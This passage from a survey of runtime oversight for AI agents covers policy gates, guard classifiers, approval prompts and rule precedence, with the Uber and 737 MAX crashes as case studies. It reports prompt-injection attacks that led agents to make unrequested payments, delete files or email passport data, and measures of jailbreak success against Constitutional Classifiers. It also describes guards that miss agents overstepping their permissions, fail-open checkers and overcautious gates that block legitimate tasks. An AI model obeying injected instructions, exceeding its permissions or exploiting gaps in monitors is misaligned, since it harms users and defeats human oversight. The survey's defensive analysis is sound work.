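Yu and colleagues tested the gate on τ²-Bench with Gemma as the agent. They scored the conversations with a hand-written set of rules, separate from the gate's own. The set had 16 airline rules and 11 retail rules, and included the two that the audit had added.

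| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes carried out | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Changes that broke the policy | 234 (66.3%) | 3 (2.6%) | 188 (30.8%) | 40 (6.9%) |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |

In retail, the agent made almost as many changes with the gate as without it, but far fewer broke the policy. Of the 40 remaining violations, 21 were wrong-card refunds or same-item exchanges, which the compiled rules had missed too.

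The airline result is harder to interpret because the gate refused 226 attempts and the agent made only a third as many changes. The 2.6 percent figure describes how the agent behaved when it acted, not how much useful work it did.

Excluding violations, the agent made 119 changes without the gate and 113 with it, which suggests the gate removed little except violations. But this count treats a change as acceptable only if it got its own yes. If one yes can cover several changes, the agent made about 223 acceptable changes without the gate, and the gate cut that number roughly in half.

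The airline test is good evidence that the gate stops forbidden changes, but weaker evidence that it doesn't block permitted work. Zwerdling and colleagues note that in 22 of the 50 airline tasks in the original τ-bench, the customer's request breaks the policy, so an agent that never changed a booking could pass nearly half of the tasks. When Yu and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, the gate cut its changes from 413 to 28 while its success rate rose from 22.8 to 46.8 percent, about what an agent that made no changes might score.

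### Legitimate work lost to the rules

Yu and colleagues also compared NOMOS with Progent, whose rules come from a model that reads each user's request. They ran both on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, with the same agent model and the same hidden attacks:

| | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
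| Progent | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

Without attacks, Progent lowered the agent's task completion rate by 16.7 percentage points and NOMOS lowered it by 8.3, though with so few tasks the difference between the two could be due to chance. Most of the attacks that got past Progent came in two tasks where the user asked the agent to pay a bill without naming the recipient's account. A policy derived from such a request cannot specify the right account. NOMOS had a standing rule that money may go only to people the user has named or already paid or received money from. This rule stopped the attacks, but in one of the two tasks the account number appeared only in the bill, so the rule also blocked the legitimate payment.

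AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote their own. They revised the banking policy after one clause interfered with harmless tasks. The AgentDojo comparison is therefore less independent than the airline and retail tests.

NOMOS reduced task completion much more for an agent working in Slack, from 90.5 to 14.3 percent, while cutting successful attacks from 70.5 percent to zero. Slack users often ask the agent to act on something it has to find first, such as a link that a colleague posted. A rule that permits only links and recipients the user has named will block those tasks along with the attacks.

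### What proofs and tests certify

A formal proof can certify much more about a rule than whether it can function. In the system that Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025) present in *VeriGuard*, a language model writes each policy as a Python function, together with a contract that states what the function must do. After the function passes a set of generated tests, a program called Nagini tries to prove

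{C_pre} p {C_post}

This means that if the condition C_pre holds before the function p runs, C_post will hold afterwards. At the airline, for example, the contract could require the function to return "deny" for any booking with more than five passengers. The proof covers every possible number of passengers, whereas a test can only try particular ones. But if the contract mistakenly gives the limit as six, Nagini will verify code that enforces that limit. A language model also writes the contract, so Miculicich and colleagues say users must check that it reflects their intent.

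In tests with four agent models, no attack in the ASB benchmark succeeded against VeriGuard. When the researchers added its stages one at a time, successful attacks fell to zero before the proof stage was added, so this benchmark can't show what the proofs contributed. On a second benchmark, which restricts what some users may do on the web, VeriGuard with GPT-4.1 blocked every forbidden action, but the rules allowed about 9 percent of the actions it blocked. The code had passed through the whole process, so these false blocks probably came from the contracts or from the model that supplies its inputs.

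Zwerdling and colleagues test ToolGuard, their code-based guard, instead of proving it correct. A model writes examples of requests that follow or break each rule, and software turns them into tests. The model then rewrites the guard code until the code passes or the model reaches a limit on attempts. Passing shows only that the code handles those examples, and if the model has misread the policy, the tests and the code can contain the same mistake. On 61 separate human-written tests, the guards passed 82 percent on average when people had matched the policy to the tools, and 75 percent when a model had done the matching.

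A proof can also cover the program that applies the rules. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) presents a rule engine written in Lean, a language for programs and machine-checked proofs. It proves that for any policy and any history of events, the engine allows a call only if the rules, as formally defined, permit it. This excludes bugs in how the engine interprets a rule, but it does not show that the rule is right. A model drafted the paper's 45 rules for τ²-Bench and people corrected them, yet two were still stricter than the benchmark's policy. Those two accounted for 164 of the 1,702 calls the gate stopped.

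### When the rule does not match the policy

A rule can pass every structural check and still reverse the policy's meaning. In a telecom test, the policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. NOMOS produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time they are legitimate.

NOMOS caught this mistake by replaying recorded conversations from an agent without a gate. In conversations where the agent completed its task, the rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests. NOMOS flags any rule that would refuse at least 90 percent of the calls to a tool in such conversations. The same condition controlled the tool that restores a suspended phone line, but there it refused none of 44 calls, so only the payment part needed fixing.

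A replay is less likely to catch a rule that is wrong only some of the time. The airline lets customers with basic economy tickets upgrade their cabin if they keep the same flights. NOMOS's basic economy rule blocked these upgrades too, because the same tool changes both flights and cabins. The hand-written rules contained the same error, so comparing the two sets did not reveal it. Yu and colleagues found it by having a stronger model review the gate's refusals and then checking the model's objections against the booking records. The check was necessary because the reviewing model can get facts wrong, as it did in 30 of its 77 disagreements with the hand-written rules in a separate audit.

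The code that tests a condition can also be looser than the policy. The banking policy forbids changes that the account holder didn't ask for, but NOMOS's code treats any payment to a known payee as requested. In one test, the user only asked a question, and an attacker's hidden instructions led the agent to send four payments of $10,000 to someone in the account's history. Yu and colleagues say the policy permits payments to known payees, but its clause about unrequested changes seems to forbid these four.

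Rules that are too strict can look like good coverage. Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs on ordinary medical tasks through their Cedar rules. In one setup, the rules blocked all 89 runs in which the agent tried to change a record. The researchers take the high block rates as a sign that the Cedar rules cover more of the policy than the 23 hand-coded ones did. But a single rule against all changes would also have blocked all 89 runs, and a replay cannot show whether an agent would have recovered by asking for the missing confirmation.

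*Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes how rules that are correct for each step can still fail to enforce the policy as a whole. Suppose refunds above $500 need a manager's approval. An agent could issue two $300 refunds for the same trip, and each would pass the check. To prevent this, the rule has to apply to the trip's total refunds, and someone has to realize that before a program can check the total.

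### When the policy does not match what people want

Proving that a rule matches the policy does not help if the policy is wrong. In one of Yu and colleagues' travel tests, hidden instructions told the agent to email the user's passport and credit card numbers to an address that the user had mentioned for another purpose. The policy let the agent send such details to any address the user had mentioned, so the gate applied the rule as written and allowed the email, which few users would want.

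A policy can also forbid actions that users want. The first version of the banking policy required a separate confirmation for each payment, but AgentDojo's users give one instruction and never reply. Yu and colleagues noticed the problem in runs without attacks and rewrote the clause.

Trial runs can expose a policy that is too strict, because legitimate tasks fail. Attack tests are more useful for finding gaps in a permissive policy, which cause no trouble until someone exploits them. VeriGuard also prompts the user to clarify ambiguities in a request before it writes the final code. This could reveal an unintended permission, but only if its questions cover it. When no user is available, VeriGuard picks the most plausible interpretation.

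### When the facts are false

A correct rule produces the wrong decision if its facts are wrong. Similarly, a driving network can obey its stopping rule while mistaking pedestrians for red lights. One NOMOS rule let an agent delete only files that the user had named. To check this, the gate searched the user's request for the file's number. In two attack runs, it matched the "1" and "2" of a numbered list in the request, and the agent deleted files 1 and 2 on the attacker's instructions.

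An attacker could also corrupt the records that the gate relies on. If a bank's rule counts everyone in the transaction history as a trusted recipient, a stranger could become one by sending the customer a small payment. Yu and colleagues point out this weakness, but their tests do not measure it because AgentDojo's attacks cannot add transactions.

Rules can also fail because the facts taken from a conversation are wrong. According to Kang and colleagues, FORGE's published airline rules search messages for words from a prepared list, so they can miss a customer who agrees in different words. VeriGuard instead extracts the facts with a language model, which handles unusual wording better but may pass wrong facts to a proved function.

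LeanGuard handles missing facts well. Unlike FORGE's Datalog engine, it treats a missing flight record as an error and blocks the call. But it cannot recognise a false fact that looks complete. Sankar and colleagues tie each confirmation to one exact action and let the agent use it only once, so approval of one change cannot authorise another. In their experiments, however, a language model stood in for the customer's confirmation screen and sometimes recorded approval incorrectly.

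## Can another model or a person oversee what rules cannot express?

A trained model or a person can enforce requirements that no symbolic rule captures, but will sometimes make mistakes. Take the requirement "give no serious help with a chemical weapon". A program could block a list of chemical names, but it would also block homework and safety leaflets, and it would let through any harmful answer that avoided the names. Whether an answer breaks the requirement depends on how much it would help someone build a weapon, and judging that requires understanding the whole conversation.

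Using a guard model, a trained model that checks another model's output, for this judgement replaces hard enforcement with soft enforcement. An auditor can check the airline's cancellation rule case by case but can't do the same for a guard model. The guard model's decisions are also harder to explain, because no single rule produced them.

The guard's verdict is uncertain, but ordinary software can enforce it strictly. Once the guard's score passes a threshold, the software can cut off the answer, and nothing the guarded model writes will restore it.

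### A guard trained from written rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic built such a guard against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which they describe in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). It starts from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content in plain language. For chemical weapons, the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry, and the forbidden list includes purifying restricted chemicals. The engineers turn the list into a guard in three steps:

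1. A language model without safety training writes questions and answers for every category on both lists.
2. Software varies these examples, for instance by paraphrasing or translating them, and adds a pool of harmless material.
3. The engineers train two language models on the results. One classifies the user's input and the other classifies the model's output.

As the answer appears on the user's screen, the output classifier estimates at each token the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. The software stops the answer if the estimate passes the threshold. When the policy changes, the engineers edit the constitution and generate new training data.

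To test an early version, the researchers invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would make the model answer nearly any forbidden question. They offered rewards of up to $15,000. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got the model to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. One report seemed to succeed, but only because a software error let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

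The 3,000 hours of testing were done on the early version, which also refused far too many harmless requests. A later version blocked over 95 percent of a set of automated attacks, compared with 14 percent for the model alone. It increased refusals of real users' requests by only 0.38 percentage points and computation by only 23.7 percent.

### Judging the whole exchange

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) changed the design in three ways. First, an "exchange classifier" judged each answer together with the question, because some harmful answers look innocent alone. It took about 50 percent more compute to run than the older pair of classifiers.

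The second change was a cascade, in which a classifier that needs little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more. The first classifier can be overcautious, because a false alarm there adds some computing time and the user never notices it. About 10 percent of exchanges reached the second stage. Together with more efficient software, the cascade cut compute to less than a fifth of what the exchange classifier used.

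The third change was to screen with a probe, a very simple activation monitor. At each token it calculates

p(harmful) = σ(W · a + b)

where a is the list of activations (the guarded model's internal numbers), W and b are numbers learned in training, and σ converts the result to a probability. Since the model has already computed the activations, the probe adds almost nothing to the cost. For one open-weight model, the researchers estimate about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against 8 billion for a small separate language model. A single odd token could set off a false alarm, so the probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens.

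In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange and escalates about 5.5 percent of them to a separate classifier. The verdict on those combines both raw scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. Paid testers attacked each system, and the researchers counted a success as serious if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions:

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious successes | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
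|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier. It flagged 0.05 percent of real traffic during a month of running in the background. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break it, and none found a universal jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

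The saving is beyond doubt, but the gain in robustness is less certain. With one serious success in 198,000 attempts, the true rate could be as high as 28 per million, above the older system's 19. A clean result from paid testers also doesn't prove that a system has no universal jailbreak. They found none for the cascade either, but experts outside the bounty programme did, after a lot of work.

The fall in refusals is also smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent reported in 2025, but when they rebuilt the older design, they measured only 0.073 percent. The final system refuses slightly more than the two designs before it.

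### Why most flags can be false

A guard that flags very few exchanges can still be wrong about most of those it flags. Suppose it checks a million exchanges, of which 10 (an invented number) are attempts to get serious help with a weapon. A flag rate of 0.05 percent gives 500 flags. If the guard catches 9 of the 10 attempts, the other 491 flags, about 98 percent of the total, are false blocks.

This happens because harmful exchanges are rare in the example. If 1,000 of the million exchanges were harmful and the guard's error rates stayed the same, it would flag 900 harmful exchanges and about 490 harmless ones, so only 35 percent of its flags would be false.

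In the first example, the guard blocks 491 harmless exchanges to catch nine harmful ones, so a flagged exchange has a 1.8 percent chance of being harmful. Blocking is worthwhile if a harmful answer is at least 55 times as bad as a false block. Help with a weapon easily meets that standard. A rude remark from the airline's agent probably doesn't, so the same guard trained to enforce politeness could do more harm than good. The response to a flag matters too, because closing an innocent user's account harms them much more than refusing one answer.

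### The same policy as rules and as a prompt

Some policies can be enforced by either a rule engine or a model. In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) wrote one security policy for agents in three forms: logical rules, ordinary Python code, and a prompt for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model. All three received the same structured facts about what each tool does and what the task allows, and had to allow or block the actions in 20 scenarios. In one kind of scenario, an agent looks up database records and then updates a project page on an outside service. Each step is acceptable by itself, but together they could leak the records.

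All three judged all 20 scenarios correctly. When the researchers removed the explicit rules from the prompt but left the facts, the model got 15 right, blocking four legitimate scenarios and allowing one forbidden one. The Python code got 16 right without its rules about combinations of steps. Writing out the full policy therefore mattered more than what applied it.

The model did worse when it had little evidence. In a separate test, the three systems had to decide whether to admit 16 tools, half of them malicious. Given only the tools' own descriptions, the model rejected none, while the logical rules rejected five malicious tools and five harmless ones. With records of what the tools did when run, all three systems classified 14 of the 16 correctly.

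The model used about 2,700 input tokens and 600 output tokens for each decision on a scenario, whereas the rule engine needed negligible computing time once experts had written the rules. The test was small, and the researchers designed the scenarios together with the policy, so a perfect score shows little about performance on unfamiliar cases.

Every system here received facts that had already been determined, so neither result shows that rules can replace a model when the facts require interpretation, such as whether a customer's message counts as a yes.

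### A guard for an agent's actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally asked its user to approve each risky command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a guard model that makes most of these decisions instead. Fixed rules first allow actions such as reading a file or editing one inside the project, and the guard model reviews the rest.

The guard's input contains only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot argue for its action, and removes tool results because they may contain an attacker's instructions. As a result, if the user writes "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the guard cannot determine whether the agent looked up that number or made it up. Removing the user's messages as well reduced misses further, but the guard then blocked actions that users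 had explicitly requested. The airline's guard failed similarly when researchers hid the conversation from it.

This guard is a cascade too, and its first stage answers yes or no in a single token. That stage wrongly blocked 8.5 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff and missed 6.6 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. The second stage reasons about whatever the first one flagged, which cut false blocks to 0.4 percent but raised misses to 17 percent. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 percent.

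In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the guard identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history.

An independent evaluation, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, used tasks with deliberately ambiguous permissions and found a much higher miss rate. This was partly because the agent could do damage through file edits, which the guard never checks. A better guard model would not fix this failure of complete mediation.

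### What people do with approval prompts

If the guard blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the system prompts the user. This assumes that the user will notice what the guard might miss. Users have knowledge that no guard has, such as which database matters, but they have to apply it to each prompt, and the evidence suggests that they mostly don't.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so this rate alone proves little. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time, and their refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The guard model blocked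 89 percent of the same commands.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user, and Anthropic has an interest in the result. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in that file.

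Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they clicked through familiar prompts because of fatigue and deadlines, so a long record of approvals is poor evidence of trust. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar drift toward approval among people who review code written by agents, with approval rates for GitHub Copilot's code rising by 9.1 percentage points as reviewers gained experience. Among people who had reviewed several agents' work, the rise was about 9 points for each of three agents, which suggests that the reviewers had changed, although all three agents could also have improved.

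A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as AI-generated. Participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI.

Asking people fewer and larger questions seems to help. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Experienced users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often, according to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work as a whole. At the airline, a clerk who reviews ten unusual refunds a day will probably catch more than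 one who has to approve every refund. Anthropic still recommends that users review actions themselves when an agent changes important live systems.

### What European law requires of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk AI systems. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to:

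- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- interpret its output correctly
- stay aware of automation bias
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities are exempt where this requirement is disproportionate under the law.

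None of this applies yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. An agent that handles airline refunds would probably fall into neither group.

Article 14 requires that people have the authority to override a system, but it sets no standard for how often they must use that authority correctly. A coding agent that asked for approval 200 times a day could give its user every power Article 14 lists, and the user could still approve everything. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The fall from 17 to 5 percent during Anthropic's sessions supports this argument,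 because the design determines the number of earlier prompts, and telling people about automation bias does not reduce that number.

### Do two overseers share the same blind spots?

Adding a second overseer helps only with errors that the first one doesn't share. Suppose one overseer misses a fraction p₁ of bad outputs and another misses p₂. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the fraction that both miss as

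p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. If they miss 10 and 5 percent and their errors are independent, ρ is zero and only 0.5 percent of bad outputs get past both. With a correlation of 0.3, the figure is about 2.5 percent. In the worst case it is 5 percent, and the weaker overseer adds nothing.

Real models are a long way from independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, mainly on whether one followed from the other, and used the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation φ between the models' errors was 0.391. For k judges, the number of independent votes they are worth is

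k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Adding more such models to the panel could never raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The panel's majority was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8 percent of the time. The test was unusually hard because it used sentence pairs on which people disagree, but Kohli found that this difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall.

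*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer, or with the same architecture, make more similar mistakes, which is a reason to choose an overseer from a different developer. But this achieved little when Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims. When they read each model's judgement with a probe, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type of probe, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. It ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent across individual pairs, so the accuracy of the particular models is a better guide than their family.

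More capable overseers make fewer mistakes, but *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that the mistakes of more capable models are also more alike. Testing two strong models separately may therefore overstate how reliable they are together.

A model that serves as both agent and overseer can also be biased toward its own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate actions such as code changes and emails. The models rated an action as safer or more correct when it appeared earlier in the conversation as their own work than when a user presented the same action in a new conversation. In one test, this made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed an attacker's hidden instructions. Telling the model that it had written the code did not have this effect. A designer can therefore avoid most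 of the bias by having the model check the action in a new conversation, but the overseer will still have the same gaps in knowledge as the agent.

Overseers that work in different ways may make fewer of the same mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. They also found that combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. Gorbett and colleagues found no such advantage when both overseers were probes, because the probes' errors were at least as correlated as the errors in the models' written answers. The benefit seems to come from combining a probe with a classifier.

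Designers can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues give both overseers a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both overseers accept both claims, they must share an error. The airline could test its guards with "the customer agreed to cancel" and "the customer did not agree to cancel". The method cannot detect cases where both overseers confidently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

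A person is the available overseer least like a model, but Anthropic's experiment suggests that people and guard models tend to miss the same dangerous commands. The guard missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught 6 of those, but would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of the guard's. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

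## Who has the last word when overseers disagree or are wrong?

When overseers disagree, the system follows the one its designers ranked highest, though that overseer can still be wrong. Designers have to set the ranking in advance because each overseer has its own rules and makes its own mistakes.

### One refund, three outcomes

Suppose a customer with an uninsured basic economy ticket, bought last week, asks for a refund because of a death in the family, and a clerk has verified the death certificate. Three checks apply to the agent's cancellation call:

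- The standard policy forbids refunds on such tickets.
- A rule added by the duty manager allows a refund after a verified death in the family.
- A fraud model flags the request, which means a clerk must approve it.

The outcome depends on how the airline ranks them:

| Scheme | What decides | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Any refusal wins | The standard policy | Refund blocked |
| The most specific rule wins | The manager's rule, which covers the fewest cases | Refund goes out |
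| Ranked list: fraud model, manager, policy | The fraud model, at the top of the list | A clerk decides |

Amazon's policy language Cedar uses the first scheme. According to its documentation, people can understand a ban without reading any of the permissions, because no permission can cancel it. Similarly, the coding agent Claude Code checks bans first, then rules that require it to prompt the user, then permissions, according to Anthropic's documentation. A ban on all `aws` commands therefore blocks even a harmless one that a narrower rule permits. Anyone who wants an exception has to write it into the ban, for example "no refunds on these tickets unless a clerk has verified a death".

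If any one overseer can block an action, false blocks also accumulate. For example, if five overseers each wrongly block 2 percent of valid refunds, and their errors are independent, together they block 1 − 0.98⁵, or almost 10 percent, of valid refunds.

If the most specific rule takes precedence, exceptions are easy to add, but anyone who can write a narrow rule can override a broad ban. It can also be unclear which rule is more specific. For example, a rule about deaths in the family and a rule about one cancelled flight are both narrow, and neither contains the other. Baracaldo notes that some systems choose the most relevant rule by how similar its text is to the request, which introduces chance into a decision that should be deterministic.

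*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) states explicitly which rule outranks which. In its example, an organisation bans all exports of regulated data, and a waiver outranks the ban only if it comes from the compliance authority named in the policy. The prototype only simulates the check on who signed the waiver.

A ranked list always gives an answer, but the answer depends on the ranking. If the airline put the duty manager's rule above the fraud model, the refund would go out without a clerk seeing it.

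### How Agentao combines the schemes

Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, combine a ranked list with refusals that nothing can cancel. Agentao is software that runs AI agents on a user's computer or inside another program. For each tool call, it decides whether to allow the call, ask a person or deny it:

1. It denies the call if a built-in safety check finds it too dangerous.
2. It denies the call if the agent is in read-only mode and the tool can change something.
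3. It denies the call if a restriction on this particular run forbids it.
4. Otherwise, it follows the first matching rule written by the host, which is the company or person running the agent.
5. If no host rule matches, it follows the first matching rule of the agent's current mode.
6. If nothing matches, it asks a person if the tool is marked as needing confirmation, and allows the call if not.

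The first three steps can only deny, and they run before any step that can grant permission. Switching the agent to "full access", the broadest mode, removes the read-only restriction and loosens the rules in step 5, but the built-in safety checks still apply.

In the refund example, the standard policy and the manager's rule are both host rules, so the one the airline lists first applies. The fraud model could run as a plug-in, which can turn "allow" into "ask" or "deny". With this setup, a clerk decides if the manager's rule comes first, and Agentao denies the refund if the standard policy does.

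Jin and colleagues say their design denies calls when authority is unclear, but step 6 is more permissive. If the airline added a tool for issuing vouchers, wrote no rule for it and forgot to mark it, the agent could use it freely. In one of their examples, a support agent may send a reply to a customer if the call includes a confidence of at least 0.9, but the model supplies that number, which is the mistake Wan and colleagues warned against.

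An "ask" rule works only if someone is there to answer and reads the request carefully. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 148 actions that went beyond the user's task ran under rules the users had written, and users had approved 133 of these actions. In Agentao, the system by Jin and colleagues, the host chooses the permitted tools in advance for jobs that run overnight, and a job ends with an error if the agent cannot finish. Jin and colleagues argue for Agentao from its design and did not measure how well it works.

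### When an overseer gives no answer

An overseer can crash, time out or return unreadable output. The system then has to either block the action or let it through without a verdict.

*Prompt-Configurable Semantic DLP for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) describes a filter that stops developers from sending confidential data to a coding agent. The filter shares the name PolicyGuard with the airline guard but is a different system. If its classifier does not return a result within ten seconds, the filter blocks the message. The paper's reason is that a leak is irreversible, while a false block only inconveniences a developer. Joshi and colleagues' system also denies the action after any internal failure.

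Other software permits actions by default, often unintentionally. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, compared the checks in 40 open-source agent systems with the checks those systems needed. In 130 cases the code conflicted with the requirement, 57 of them because the code treated a failure as an acceptable result. One checker asked a model whether each tool call followed the policy, then allowed the call if the reply was empty or unreadable or never came. Two later guards would have blocked the call if they had received an error, but the checker had already turned the error into an ordinary approval.

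Cedar takes a third approach and skips any rule that produces an error. Its designers worried that an application with 100 working rules might suddenly deny every request because of a mistake in the 101st. Skipping a broken rule is safe if the rule is a permission, since that can only lead to more refusals, but skipping a ban can let a forbidden action through. For example, if a missing flight record caused an error in the airline's ban on refunding flown trips, Cedar could allow the refund under another rule. Cedar reports the error along with its decision, so the airline's software could still refuse the refund.

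Blocking by default suits the airline's refunds. If the checker fails overnight, most customers wait only a few extra hours. On an aircraft, a failed checker that blocked every command to the controls would be disastrous, but letting every command through unchecked could also crash the plane. An aircraft needs a fallback that keeps it flying. A robot could keep a few emergency actions that engineers approved in advance, such as stopping or backing away from a person.

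Designers also have to consider deliberate failures. An attacker who can crash the checker can get anything approved if the system permits by default, or shut the service down if it blocks by default. Chepuri and Srivastava (2026) point out in *AuthGuard-R* that false warnings could keep a robot stopped without making it do anything dangerous.

### The Uber test car

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo, and Uber had disabled Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking for automated driving. According to Streetsblog USA, Uber said its driving system was not compatible with Volvo's brakes at the time.

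The US National Transportation Safety Board reported on the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. It detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, according to Smart Cities Dive, when it could no longer avoid her within its braking limits. Uber's design did not allow emergency braking just to make a crash less severe, and relied on the operator to step in.

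The operator was looking down towards her phone. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. *Blind Spot*, an account of the crash, adds that Uber's developers had disabled the software's emergency manoeuvres because the manoeuvres were erratic. The car slowed gradually instead, and alerted the operator only about 0.2 seconds before impact.

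The car was travelling at 40 mph and was about 21 metres from impact when it detected the emergency. Braking immediately at 5 m/s², the rate in the earlier braking example, would have cut the impact speed to roughly 23 mph. The investigators concluded that ruling out braking when a crash was unavoidable increased the risk. They also found that turning off Volvo's systems without fully replacing them had removed a layer of protection.

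Erratic emergency braking is dangerous, but Uber dealt with it by removing the override, which left the operator to catch every hazard the system missed. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's braking available during automated driving. According to Fortune (2019), Uber also told investigators that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

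The Boeing 737 MAX crashes involved MCAS, a rule-based function that could push the aircraft's nose down, rather than a neural network. Albright (2019) explains that the MAX's larger engines made it unstable in some rare conditions, and that Boeing added MCAS to compensate without needing a new type certificate or extra pilot training.

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, so MCAS pushed it down. The pilots repeatedly raised the nose, but MCAS kept pushing it back down. A faulty sensor triggered MCAS again on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people.

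Indonesia's official report on the Lion Air crash lists nine contributing factors, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*. One was that MCAS relied on a single sensor, so one false reading was enough to trigger it. Another problem was the assumption that pilots would respond to a malfunction within three seconds. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* says the Lion Air pilots took longer, and quotes the report's finding that they did not understand the malfunction or know how to resolve it. Associated Press' *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* says nobody had told them how to respond quickly if MCAS malfunctioned.

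The crashes show that an override can be dangerous even if it is simple, deterministic and follows its rule exactly. MCAS had no learned weights, and no argument could change its output. These properties are usually advantages in an overseer, but they did not help when its only input was false, and they made it keep repeating the same mistake.

### How much evidence, and for how long?

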